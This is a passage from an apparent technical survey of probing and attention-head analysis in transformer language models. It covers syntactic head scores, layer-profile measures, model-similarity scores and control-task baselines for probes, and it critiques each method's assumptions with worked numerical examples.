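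The requirement that a syntactic head score "10% higher" than the baseline can mean ten percentage points higher or a tenth higher. In the table above, the head for adjectives leads by 7.3 points, which is 10.7% of the baseline, so it qualifies only on the second reading. The same is true of Clark and colleagues' best heads for adverbs and auxiliaries. No head could qualify for verb particles on either reading, because the offset baseline already gets 91.4% of them right. Yet the best head for particles removes nine tenths of the baseline's errors, while the head for adjectives removes less than a quarter.

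Voita and colleagues' rule is still in use. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads of GPT-2 Small. An earlier study had selected these heads because they link verbs to their subjects at least 10% more often than always choosing the word before the verb would. Timkey and Linzen found mixed evidence that the heads affect the model's predictions.

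### A common score and a significance test

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, replaced these rules with one score for every role. For each token, they define the set of tokens that a head with a given role should attend to, which they call a sieve:

- For a *local* head, it is the token itself and its neighbours up to two positions away.
- For a *syntactic* head, it is the tokens that a parser links to the current token as subject, object, adjective or adverb.
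- For a *delimiter* head, it is the special markers.
- For a *block* head, it is the tokens of the same sentence, when the input has two sentences.

The bias score is the mean attention to this set divided by the mean attention to all tokens:

β = (a / |S|) / (1 / n)

Here a is the total attention to the set, |S| is the number of tokens in the set, and n is the number of tokens in the input. The 1 is the sum of each row of weights. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on a two-token set in a 20-token sentence. The mean attention to the set is 0.3 and the mean attention to all tokens is 0.05, so the score is 0.3 / 0.05 = 6. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1 for every role.

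A head's score varies from one input to the next, and a few very high values can raise the average. Pande and colleagues show a head that would get a role if they looked only at whether its average is at least 3, but not if they also considered the spread. They therefore test the null hypothesis that the true mean is at or below a threshold τ:

z = (mean of β − τ) / (s / √N)

In this formula, s is the standard deviation of the scores and N is the number of inputs. The test is one-tailed because only a mean above the threshold is evidence for the role. If p is below 0.05, the head gets the role. A head can have several roles because each role is tested separately.

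A head might score 1, meaning no preference, on 900 of 1,000 sentences and 24 on the other 100. Its mean would be 3.3 and its standard deviation 6.9. With τ = 3, z would be about 1.4 and p about 0.08, so the head would not get the role. With 2,000 sentences in the same proportions, z would be 1.9 and p about 0.03, and the head would get the role even though its behavior had not changed. The test guards against an average that is high by luck, but it does not show whether that average is typical of most sentences. The share of sentences with a score above 3, here 10%, would show this directly.

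Pande and colleagues set the threshold τ to 3 because the mean of all their scores was about 2.8. Only 1.8% of their p-values were between 0.05 and 0.95, which they take as a sign that the test gives clear results. But with 1,000 inputs the standard errors are small, so most means would be clearly above or below almost any threshold.

They also describe the threshold as consistent across roles. In fact it is much stricter for roles with large sets. For a 20-token input, a head needs the following share of its attention to reach a score of 3:

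| Role | Tokens in the set | Attention needed |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 1 | 0.15 |
| Delimiter | 2 | 0.30 |
| Local | 5 | 0.75 |
| Block, with two equally long sentences | 10 | impossible |

If two sentences are equally long, a token in either one can have a block score of at most about 2. Yet Pande and colleagues report block heads in every layer for a task that uses pairs of paraphrases, which tend to have similar lengths. Their calculation probably differed from the published formula, perhaps by counting the empty tokens that pad short inputs.

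### Overlapping roles

Pande and colleagues trained their own copies of BERT-Base and then fine-tuned them for four tasks: matching questions with answers, finding duplicate questions, finding paraphrases and classifying sentiment. On average, 73% of the heads were delimiter heads, and 9% had none of the four roles. If attention to the separator is a way of doing nothing, as Clark and colleagues suspect, many of these delimiter heads may be idle most of the time.

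Between 42.1% and 88.8% of the syntactic heads, depending on the task, were also local heads, with a mean of 70.9%. Local and syntactic scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.85 across heads. Heads for subjects often also attended to the following tokens, and heads for objects often also attended to the preceding ones. Pande and colleagues attribute the overlap to the short distance between syntactically related words, since a head that attends to neighbours will also attend to those words.

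A head can get a syntactic label by responding only to position, because the bias score compares it with even attention and not with a fixed offset. In Clark and colleagues' data, the next word is the right noun for 68.3% of adjectives. A head that always puts 0.9 of its attention on the next token would therefore have a mean score of at least 0.683 × 0.9 × 20 = 12.3 for adjectives in 20-token sentences, four times the threshold. The significance test makes the scores more reliable but does not replace a comparison with a fixed offset.

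Syntactic heads were most common in layers 6 to 8, but nearly every layer had at least three, except the last two, which had very few. The heads with the most roles were in layers 5 to 9 for three of the tasks and in the early layers for duplicate questions. In the last three layers, delimiter heads were often the only ones with any role. Fine-tuning changed the scores mainly in the last four layers, where attention to the separator fell and attention within the same sentence rose.

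### Mismatched words and labels

Besides relying on position, a head might link words such as "introduce" and "legislation" wherever they appear because they often occur together. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, designed two control tasks to detect such heads in BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base. The first keeps the pair of words but changes the form of one to make the sentence ungrammatical, as in "members of the committee introduction legislation". The second keeps the sentence but pairs a word with a random, syntactically unrelated one and labels the pair as, say, verb and subject. Ma, Wang and colleagues lowered the rank of any head that scored well on either control, since it was probably not following the relation.

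They ranked heads for subjects, objects, noun modifiers, adverbs and coreference with two kinds of method. One uses the largest weights, as Clark and colleagues did, but counts a prediction as correct if the right word is among the top three. The other hides one word of a pair and looks for the word whose attention changes most. Each kind also has a version that takes the length of the value vectors into account. The table gives the average top-three accuracy, in per cent, of BERT's five highest-ranked heads under the method of largest weights:

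| Test pairs | Ranked without controls | Ranked with both controls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| Correct pairs of words that rarely occur together | 41.4 | 45.2 |
| Pairs in ungrammatical sentences | 67.8 | 53.4 |
| Random pairs | 18.2 | 10.2 |

Without the controls, the supposedly syntactic heads did better on ungrammatical sentences than on correct ones, which supports the worry about familiar word pairs. The drop in the last two rows is unsurprising, because Ma and colleagues chose heads that do badly on such material. The improvement on rare pairs is better evidence, because the controls did not select for it. This improvement averaged 9.2 points for BERT and 4.1 for RoBERTa across the four methods.

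Even with the controls, the selected heads score almost as high on ungrammatical sentences as on correct ones. This may not be a fault. People can still tell how the words relate in "the committee introduction legislation", and a head that follows syntax might also link the right words despite one wrong ending. If so, the control would lower the ranking of some genuine syntactic heads.

The controls also made the two kinds of method agree more. Without them, the rank correlation between the methods' orderings of the 144 heads was below 0.38 for BERT and below 0.49 for RoBERTa, so the choice of method largely determined which heads counted as syntactic. The controls raised the correlation by between 0.10 and 0.79 for BERT and between 0.14 and 0.53 for RoBERTa, depending on the relation and the pair of methods. Adding ordinary random labels to these controls did not increase the agreement further.

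The controls also made the rankings more stable across texts. Ma and colleagues grouped the sentences by length, by number of clauses and by the distance between the two words, and ranked the heads within each group. The correlations between these rankings ranged from 0.75 to 0.96 with both controls, but were as low as 0.22 without them. The top heads were mostly in the middle layers either way, but without controls more of them were in the lowest layers, where hidden states are closest to the input words.

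### Heads over the course of training

Researchers have also used these scores to see when specialised heads appear. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT-Base from scratch, took the best head for each relation and combined their predictions into one attachment score. The score jumped at the start of a steep improvement in word prediction between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The model's accuracy at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair rose soon afterwards. Across models trained with different random seeds, however, higher attachment scores were not associated with higher accuracy on this test.

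The amount of training text matters as well as the training time. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained small BERT models on fixed datasets of different sizes and found that the attachment score of the best heads rose sharply over a narrow range of dataset sizes. The paper also analyses a simplified mathematical model of attention, in which heads trained on too little data can differ only because they fit chance patterns in the sample. Different attention patterns alone therefore do not show that heads have specialised in anything useful.

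*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) followed a more specific kind of head through the training of two Pythia decoders, with 14 million and 410 million parameters. The study used nouns with two meanings, such as "lamb" in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", and measured each head's attention from the noun to the word that determines its meaning. It also measured how well the distances between the noun's hidden states in different sentences predicted human ratings of how related the meanings were. At the end of training, these distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for the small model and 52% for the larger one.

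In the small model, this figure and the attention of two heads in layer 3 both rose abruptly between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Many things in a model change early in training, so the coincidence is weak evidence by itself. The clue also always came directly before the noun, so any head that attends to the previous word would attend to it.

Rivière and Trott therefore subtracted each head's average attention to previous words. Both heads still attended more to the clue at some stages of training, but by the end only head 2 did so significantly. When they moved the clue away from the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to "friendly", but head 2 attended mainly to "of". Head 2 therefore seems to respond to modifiers only when they come directly before the noun. When the clue was a verb, as in "He swung the bat", the heads that attended to it were almost all different.

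The larger model had 11 heads that passed the subtraction test. Some of its heads, such as head 14 in layer 1, also attended to clues that had moved or that belonged to another part of speech. The small model's distances fit the human ratings less well with the two heads switched off than with two other heads in the same layer switched off. In the larger model, the same comparison gave a difference of only about 0.001 in the share of variation explained, and no difference in the best layer.

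Nine more versions of the small model, trained from different random seeds, developed such heads at about the same time. But the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of these models and in layer 4 in the rest, so the architecture and training text alone don't determine its layer.

It is unclear whether these heads have anything to do with ambiguity. "Marinated" modifies "lamb", so a head that links adjectives to nouns would behave the same way. Rivière and Trott suggest a test with unambiguous nouns, as in "marinated pork", but have not run it.

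### The shape of attention matrices

Some researchers summarise the shape of whole attention matrices instead of studying individual relations. In *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, AlMarri (2026) used such summaries to predict whether a sentence is acceptable English. The matrices came from a BERT-Base model fine-tuned on the same task.

The method treats each head's matrix as a network of tokens. The distance between two tokens is 1 minus the average of the two weights between them, and a minimum spanning tree connects all the tokens. In the invented matrix for "United canceled the flight", the distance between "canceled" and "flight" is 1 − (0.76 + 0.75)/2 = 0.245. The tree consists of this link, the–flight (0.55) and United–canceled (0.60), which happens to be the correct syntax tree. But the summary contains only ten statistics about the three lengths,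 such as their mean, sum and spread. It doesn't record which words are connected, so it can't distinguish a correct tree from a wrong one with the same lengths.

With ten statistics for each of the 144 heads, a sentence has 1,440 features, from which a linear classifier predicts acceptability. AlMarri compared this with four simpler statistics per head: how spread out the attention is, how much goes to the token itself, how large the largest weights are and how much the two directions differ. The measure is the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions:

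| Predictor | Sentences from the same sources as the training data | Sentences from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of attention | 0.585 | 0.438 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| The fine-tuned BERT itself | 0.599 | 0.545 |
| Sentence length | 0 | 0 |
| Most frequent label | 0 | 0 |

The shape features carry information about acceptability, but the simple statistics score higher on both sets. On sentences from other sources, the simple statistics lead by 0.070, with a 95% interval from a tiny advantage for the shape features to an advantage of 0.140 for the simple statistics. The study therefore gives no reason to prefer the more elaborate shape features.

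Sentence length can still be recovered from the shape features, despite the zero for it. A spanning tree over n tokens has n − 1 links, so dividing the sum of the link lengths by their mean and adding 1 gives n. In the example, the sum is 1.395 and the mean is 0.465, which gives 4. A linear classifier can't do this division, but a more flexible one could.

The sentences from other sources also come from only six linguistic publications, one of which supplies 210 of the 497. When AlMarri resampled whole publications instead of single sentences, the 95% interval for BERT's own score widened from 0.464–0.623 to 0.290–0.673.

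## Comparing layers and models

Vigneaux and colleagues got their best syntax trees from layer 8 in both BERT-Base and GPT-J, but GPT-J has more than twice as many layers, so its layer 8 comes relatively earlier. Other differences between models are harder to correct for than the number of layers. Even within one model, two researchers can locate the same property in different layers because they extract the vectors or interpret the layer profile differently.

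### Obstacles to comparing two profiles

Researchers usually correct for differences in depth by using relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used it to plot models with different numbers of layers on one axis. The scale is coarse for small models. One layer covers 8% of BERT-Base but less than 2% of Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, so a gap of five percentage points between their peaks is not meaningful. Using relative depth also assumes that every layer contributes equally.

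A model's width matters because longer hidden states give a probe more weights. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, trained linear regressions on about 3,200 words at a time. Hidden states have 1,024 numbers per word in BERT-Large and 5,120 in Qwen3-32B. When there are more numbers per word than training words, a regression can fit the training labels perfectly even if they are random, unless a penalty keeps the weights small.

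The penalty makes the scale of the hidden states matter. If the entries at one layer are ten times smaller than at another, the probe needs weights ten times larger to make the same predictions, and a penalty on squared weights is a hundred times higher. Every layer adds to the hidden states, so they usually grow with depth. A fixed penalty can therefore favour later layers unless researchers rescale the entries first.

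Tokenizers also differ, so a rare word may be one token in one model and three in another. When a word is split, researchers use the last piece, as Li and Subramani did, or average the pieces. To represent a whole sentence, they use the start marker, the last token or an average. This choice can change the lower part of a profile considerably, as Koto and colleagues found with their discourse probes.

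### Peak, saturation and gain

Here is an invented profile for a model with eight layers:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 60 | 76 | 84 | 87 | 90 | 92 | 93 | 91 | 86 |
| Gain over previous layer | | 16 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −5 |

The score peaks at layer 6, at a relative depth of 75%. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) defines the *saturation layer* as the first to reach 95% of the peak score. That threshold is 88.4% here, and layer 4 is the first to reach it, at a depth of 50%. The largest *gain over the previous layer* comes at layer 1, at a depth of 12.5%. Whether the property appears to be in the late, middle or early layers therefore depends on the measure.

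Noise can easily move the peak, since layers 5 and 6 differ by only one point. The saturation layer is steadier, but it depends on where the scores start. For English inflection in BERT-Base, the highest score in the earlier table is 0.977, and 95% of that is 0.928. The embeddings already score 0.934, so inflection would saturate at layer 0, before the first transformer layer. One remedy is to set the threshold at 95% of the rise from the embeddings' score to the highest score. In the invented profile, this moves the saturation layer from 4 to 5.

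He et al. used the measure to compare grammar with meaning. Their probes predicted whether a sentence was acceptable from the hidden state of its last token. The grammar tasks used pairs such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter", and the meaning tasks used pairs such as "Helmet can absorb shocks" and "Cap can absorb shocks". In six Llama and Qwen models, performance on the grammar tasks generally saturated and peaked in lower layers than performance on the meaning tasks.

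The 95% rule probably did not create this order, because it is more lenient for tasks with lower scores, and the conceptual tasks saturated later despite scoring lower. If guessing gives 50%, a task that peaks at 70% saturates after 83% of its rise above chance, while one that peaks at 97% saturates after 90%. The conceptual tasks tested knowledge about objects, such as that helmets absorb shocks, so the result may not extend to other kinds of meaning, such as who did what to whom.

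### Information that the previous layer lacks

A layer's score reflects all the information passed on from earlier layers, as well as any that the layer adds. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that it also matters where a model adds the information. In a traditional pipeline, for comparison, part-of-speech tagging is the step that adds the tags, even though later components may keep using them.

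The plain gain in the table above can miss new information if a layer loses something at the same time. Suppose a probe labels 80 of 100 words correctly from layer 3 and also 80 from layer 4, but 10 of the second 80 are words that it got wrong before. The plain gain is zero. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore give the probe both layers at once:

Gₗ = Acc([hₗ ; hₗ₋₁]) − Acc(hₗ₋₁)

Acc is the probe's accuracy, and the square brackets mean that the two hidden states are joined end to end. In the example, a probe given both layers could label up to 90 words correctly, a gain of 10 points. The formula adapts an earlier method that joined each layer to the input embeddings rather than the layer below. To compare tasks, Kunz and Kuhlmann set negative gains to zero and divide each layer's gain by the sum of the gains across all layers.

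They tested two pairs of tasks on seven BERT models, each trained on a different language. One pair separates words that have their most frequent part of speech from words that do not, such as "book" used as a verb. The other asks for the position of the word on which a given word depends (its parent), or of that word's own parent (the grandparent). In "United canceled the flight", the parent of "the" is "flight" and the grandparent is "canceled". These are averages over the seven models:

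| Task | Peak layer | Layer with largest gain Gₗ | Share of gains from layers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent part of speech | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Less frequent part of speech | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

The peaks follow the expected order, with the harder task of each pair in a higher layer, but the gains do not. For the less frequent parts of speech, the largest gain comes earlier than for the most frequent ones, probably because a probe can't label these words without context, which layer 1 is the first to provide. Grandparents do depend somewhat less on the first three layers than parents do, though. Niu and colleagues also found that all the edge-probing tasks gain most in the first four layers. Much of what a probe uses in a middle layer seems to be simple information about neighbouring words that was added in much earlier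 layers.

Joining the layers made little difference. On average, it changed the shares by 5.6 percentage points for parts of speech and 3.9 for parents and grandparents, so the slope of an ordinary profile gives nearly the same result. Joining also doubles the probe's inputs, which could itself change the score. Joining the lower layer to random numbers instead would show how much of the change comes from the probe's size. The method also counts information as new twice if it becomes hard to read at one layer and easy again at the next.

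The results also varied greatly between models. For the less frequent parts of speech, the peak was at layer 4 in the Hebrew model and layer 11 in the German one. Layer 1 accounted for 47% of the gains for parents in the Czech model and none in the Hebrew and Turkish ones. The models differ in their training texts and sometimes in other details, so the variation can't be attributed to the languages.

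### Three ways to extract a word's vector

Tikhomirova and Wulff tested how far a profile depends on the text around the probed word. They used 58 psycholinguistic features, most of them based on people's ratings or reactions. Examples are how concrete or pleasant a word is, how early people learn it and how fast they recognise it. Others, such as word frequency, come from text collections. In five encoders and five decoders, a linear regression predicted each feature from each layer, with words in three settings:

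- The word stood alone.
- The word stood in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?"
- The word stood in 50 sentences from the web, and the researchers averaged its 50 vectors.

For every feature, the two settings with context gave higher selectivity than the isolated word, with a median improvement of 0.112. The profiles for isolated words had sharper and later peaks, while words in context stayed at 80% to 90% of their peak selectivity through much of the network. These differences were about as large as the differences between models. If one study probes BERT with isolated words and another probes Llama with sentences, comparing their profiles can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the method.

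An isolated word is also an unusual input for a decoder, because the decoder then has no earlier words to draw on. So the lower scores may reflect how decoders handle one-word texts rather than what they encode about words in normal use.

The best layer for a feature also depended on the score. By selectivity, the final layer was never the best for any feature in any model. The last fifth of the layers contained 7% of the encoders' best layers by selectivity, but 30% by R², the share of variation that the regression explains. The scores differ because Tikhomirova and Wulff computed selectivity as R² for the real values minus R² for shuffled ones. On new words, a regression trained on shuffled values does worse than always guessing the average, so its R² is negative, here as low as −0.58, and subtracting it raises the selectivity. A layer with an R² of 0.50 and a shuffled R² of −0.02 has a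 selectivity of 0.52, while a layer with 0.45 and −0.15 has 0.60, even though its predictions are worse. In decoders, the last fifth held under 1% of the best layers by either score, so the finding that the last layers are rarely best is much safer there.

The order of the features was more stable than their exact positions. Tikhomirova and Wulff summarised each profile by its centre of gravity, computed from selectivity instead of learned weights. Word frequency tended to come early, and pleasantness and concreteness late. When the words appeared in many sentences, the rank correlation between any two models' orders was above 0.30, and between some models of the same type it exceeded 0.70. The agreement remained without frequency and the other features derived from texts. But a correlation of 0.30 is weak, and all the words were English.

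### The choice of module within a layer

Most profiles use the hidden state at the end of each layer, but probes can also use vectors computed within the layer. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) compared vectors from eight points in each layer. They did more than 144,000 probing runs, about 54,000 of them on nine Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models and the rest on image models.

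The best place in the language models was usually the second normalisation step, at 50% to 70% of the depth. In the notation hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ, this step rescales hₗ₋₁ + aₗ, the sum after the attention part, before the feed-forward part receives it. The table gives average accuracies in per cent on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages:

| Input to the probe | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-1B | Llama3-8B | Gemma3-12B |
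|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final hidden state | 57.6 | 56.6 | 59.9 | 61.5 |
| Hidden state at 60% depth | 58.3 | 55.5 | 61.3 | 62.6 |
| Normalised vector at 60% depth | 61.1 | 58.6 | 62.3 | 64.2 |
| Best of all layers and modules | 61.6 | 58.6 | 62.8 | 64.3 |

Across the nine models, moving from the final layer to 60% depth added about 0.5 points on average. Using the normalised vector at that depth added 2.44 points, so the choice of module mattered more than the choice of layer for these tasks. Odonnat and colleagues chose the module and the depth after seeing results on the same tasks, so the gain on new tasks would probably be smaller.

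Part of the advantage may come from vector length. Without normalisation, a few tokens with very long vectors can dominate the average over a text. Normalisation makes the lengths more equal, which would help a probe without adding any information.

Skean and colleagues had found larger gains from changing the layer alone. In tests of Pythia, Llama3, Mamba, BERT and other models on 32 tasks, an intermediate layer beat the final one by 2% to 16% on average. Some of their tasks, such as grouping similar texts, use the distances between vectors directly. Those distances reflect every direction in the final layer, including unhelpful ones that a trained classifier can ignore, which could explain the larger gains.

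Neither study tested parts of speech or syntax. The module may matter for syntax too, since Vigneaux and colleagues got their best trees from three models at about this point in a layer.

### Linguistic signatures

A probe shows whether a property can be decoded from a layer, but that property may have little effect on how the layer arranges sentences. In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2024) therefore work in the opposite direction, predicting the distances between hidden states from linguistic properties. The current version covers 43 models from 10 families. Besides decoder transformers, it includes recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba, which process text without attention.

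The material is about 7,700 artificial sentences with 12 known features, such as the main verb's lemma and the type of relative clause. In "the senator that met the lawyer", the senator is the subject of the relative clause, and in "the senator that the lawyer met", the object. The method has three steps for each layer:

1. Take the hidden state of each sentence's final full stop and compute the distance between every pair of sentences.
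2. For every pair, record on which features the two sentences differ, and learn a formula that turns these differences into a predicted distance.
3. Shuffle the differences for one feature at a time and measure how much worse the predictions become on new sentences.

The formula in step 2 is

d̂ᵢⱼ = √(fᵢⱼᵀ W fᵢⱼ)

where fᵢⱼ lists the differences between sentences i and j, and W is a learned matrix of weights for features and pairs of features. Training makes the ranking of the predicted distances match that of the real ones as closely as possible. For example, suppose W gives clause type a weight of 4 and tense a weight of 1, with no interaction. Two sentences that differ only in clause type then have a predicted distance of 2, those that differ only in tense have 1, and those that differ in both have √5, or 2.24.

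If the rank correlation with the real distances is 0.60, and shuffling clause type lowers it to 0.35, the importance of clause type is 0.25. If shuffling tense lowers it to 0.55, the importance of tense is 0.05. The list of all the importances is the layer's *linguistic signature*. It has the same length for every model, so layers can be compared even when their hidden states differ in width.

Jalouzot and colleagues compare whole models using dynamic time warping instead of relative depth. This method keeps the layers in order but can match one layer in a short model with several in a long one. If one model's layers have the signatures A, B, C and another's have A, B, B, B, C, the two models match perfectly.

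The signatures show, for example, that the type of relative clause is by far the most important feature in layer 14 of Pythia-6.9B, where sentences with the same type form clear clusters. The same is true of layer 21 of Mamba-790M, a much smaller model with a different architecture. But in layer 16 of Qwen3-4B, which is a transformer like Pythia-6.9B and closer to it in size, clause type has little importance and the clusters are weak. In another comparison, the verb's lemma is moderately important in layer 8 of Pythia-1.4B but much more important in layer 11 of Qwen3-4B. Jalouzot and colleagues chose these layers as the closest and farthest matches at similar depths, so they are extreme cases.

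Across all the models, release date and family best predicted which models had similar signatures. The number of parameters, the amount of training text and the number of layers mattered less, and the type of architecture hardly mattered. Many aspects of design and training changed together over time, so the analysis can't identify which of them changed the signatures. The role of family may also be slightly overstated, because leaving out Pythia-2.8B made its family look more uniform. Jalouzot and colleagues excluded it partly because its results did not resemble those of its neighbours in the family, and they suspect that the published model is faulty.

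In many families, the signatures of the last layers become similar again to those of the first. Jalouzot and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model must finally turn its hidden states back into words. A simpler explanation may be how poorly the 12 features predict the distances at both ends of the network, where the correlations are about 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle. Where the features explain little, all the importances are small, so the signatures are similar whatever the layers encode. Dividing each signature by its sum would show whether the similarity is due only to the small importances.

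### General similarity scores

Researchers more often compare layers by computing a single score for how similar two sets of hidden states are, without any linguistic labels. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distances between all pairs of sentences in each model and correlates the two lists. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works similarly. These scores can compare models of any width, but they don't show whether two layers are similar because of syntax, vocabulary or sentence length.

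The result of a comparison also depends on which similarity score is used. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) ran 24 scores through six tests in which the right answer was known or could reasonably be assumed. No score was best throughout. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models.

The table gives results for BERT models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. A high value in the layer order column means that a score rates neighbouring layers as more similar than distant ones. In the next two columns, a high value means that the score separates models by how many of their training labels were random (random labels) or by how reliable an artificial clue in their training texts was (shortcuts). The last column gives the correlation between the score and the similarity of the models' predictions. A perfect result in any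 column is 1.

| Similarity score | Layer order | Random labels | Shortcuts | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| RSA | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Cosine after rotating one set onto the other | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Projection-weighted correlation (PWCCA) | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.32 |

All five scores order the layers of one model almost perfectly, so this test is little help in choosing among them. They do much worse at detecting shortcuts, a task closer to the linguist's question of whether two models rely on the same features of a text.

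Small technical choices also affect the results. Two of the 24 scores differ only in that one first scales each set of vectors to the same overall size. On the test with random labels, that one reached 0.49 and the other 0.86. Klabunde and colleagues fine-tuned all their language models and, except in the test of layer order, used only final layers. The ranking may therefore be different for the middle layers of language models that have not been fine-tuned.

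### Models, tasks and languages covered

Even with good measures, probing results can't be compared if every study uses its own models and tasks. *Holmes*, by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, reviews 274 probing studies, which together covered 289 tasks and 161 models. Only three models had been tested on more than a fifth of the tasks, and part-of-speech tagging, the most popular task, had been tried on 23% of the models.

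Their benchmark, Holmes, fills many of these gaps by testing 59 models on 208 English datasets covering 66 linguistic phenomena, always with linear probes. Scores were higher for word forms and syntax than for meaning, reasoning and discourse. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, encoders won 52% of their comparisons with other models, and decoders won 21%.

Holmes uses only the last layer, however, so it provides no layer profiles and may put decoders at a disadvantage. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the last layers of decoders were especially poor sources of information about words. Probing each model at its best layer, chosen on separate data, would be fairer. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Graichen and colleagues found that encoders also tend to beat decoders of the same size on BLiMP, which requires no probe. BLiMP tests whether a model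 gives the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability.

Holmes ranks models by winning rate, which can also make small differences look large because it counts how often a model outscores others, but not by how much. Training models to follow instructions raised their winning rate for word forms by 10% on average, which is compatible with He and colleagues' finding that it barely changed probe scores at any layer.

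The review by Graichen and colleagues shows that the evidence on syntax is narrow. Its 337 articles, published up to July 2025, contain 1,015 results, of which 58% concern BERT and its variants. English is the only language studied in 69% of the articles and is included in 91%. There are almost no probing-only studies of decoders, and the number for encoders fell from 24 in 2022 to 9 in 2023. Newer work, such as that of Jalouzot and colleagues, adds many decoders but not more languages.

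Graichen and colleagues planned to combine the findings of all the articles into one account of what transformers learn about syntax, but the studies defined and measured syntactic phenomena too differently. They instead compared only the BLiMP scores, which 25 of the articles reported in usable form. Many articles also did not give the full name of the model. "BERT" can mean a network of 12 or 24 layers, and a reader who doesn't know which can't convert a layer number into a relative depth.

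## Control tasks, untrained models and other baselines for probes

Comparisons between layers and models depend on probe scores, but a probe can score highly without detecting anything about language. It can fit any labels if it has few training examples, and memorise which words go with which labels if it has many.

### Labels that a linear probe can always fit

Cover (1965) worked out how flexible a linear classifier is. There are 2ᴺ ways to sort N points into two classes. In D dimensions, the number of these labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

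S(N, D) = 2 · Σ (N − 1 choose k), for k from 0 to D − 1

The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no D of them lie on one such boundary. For four points in two dimensions, it gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8, half of the 16 possible labellings. The boundary can separate every labelling if N is at most D, and exactly half of them if N = 2D. Adding a constant term to the probe increases D by one.

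Suppose a researcher probes 40 sentences, each represented by a vector of 2,048 numbers. Because there are far fewer sentences than dimensions, a linear probe can fit all 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) ways of giving each sentence one of two labels. It will separate the sentences perfectly whether they are labelled as questions and statements or by coin flips. With 4,096 sentences, the probe could still fit half of all labellings.

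Held-out testing exposes this kind of success, because a probe trained on coin flips gets only about 50% of new sentences right. However, Cover also found that the training points usually don't determine a new point's label unless they outnumber the classifier's capacity, here 4,096. With 40 training sentences, boundaries that fit all of them can put the same new sentence in different classes, so the test score still depends on which boundary the training procedure produces.

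Small test sets are also a problem. Bhattacharyya and Wein probed every head of Llama-3-8B with 30 test sentences. A probe that guesses between two answers gets at least 20 of 30 (67%) right about 5% of the time, so about 50 of the 1,024 heads would score that high by chance.

More data solves both of these problems, but a probe can still do well on new sentences by recognising words that also occurred in the training sentences. The Penn Treebank has about 950,000 training words, far too many for a linear probe to fit an arbitrary label for each occurrence. Fitting one arbitrary label per distinct word is much easier, because all occurrences of a word have similar vectors.

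### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this kind of memorisation directly. They assigned each distinct word in the Penn Treebank one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, chosen at random in proportion to how common the tags are, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. If "flight" is assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, for example, it has that tag in every sentence. Context doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify the word and map it to its memorised tag. The highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus any correct guesses made by chance on the rest.

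For dependency edges, the probe picks the word that a given word depends on. The control task randomly assigns each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. If "the" gets the last-word rule, its correct answer in "United canceled the flight" is "flight", which is also correct in the real dependency tree.

The table gives both accuracies and their difference, the selectivity, in per cent for the first layer of ELMo. The bilinear probe is the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, and the MLPs have 1,000 units in each intermediate step:

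| Probe | Parts of speech | Control | Selectivity | Edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one intermediate step | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two intermediate steps | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On parts of speech, the simpler MLP is 0.1 points better than the linear probe but 21.6 points better at memorising random tags, so its small advantage on the real task could come from memorisation. For edges, the paper's text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but its table lists this figure for a version trained with dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training. Without dropout, all three probes memorise the edge rules well.

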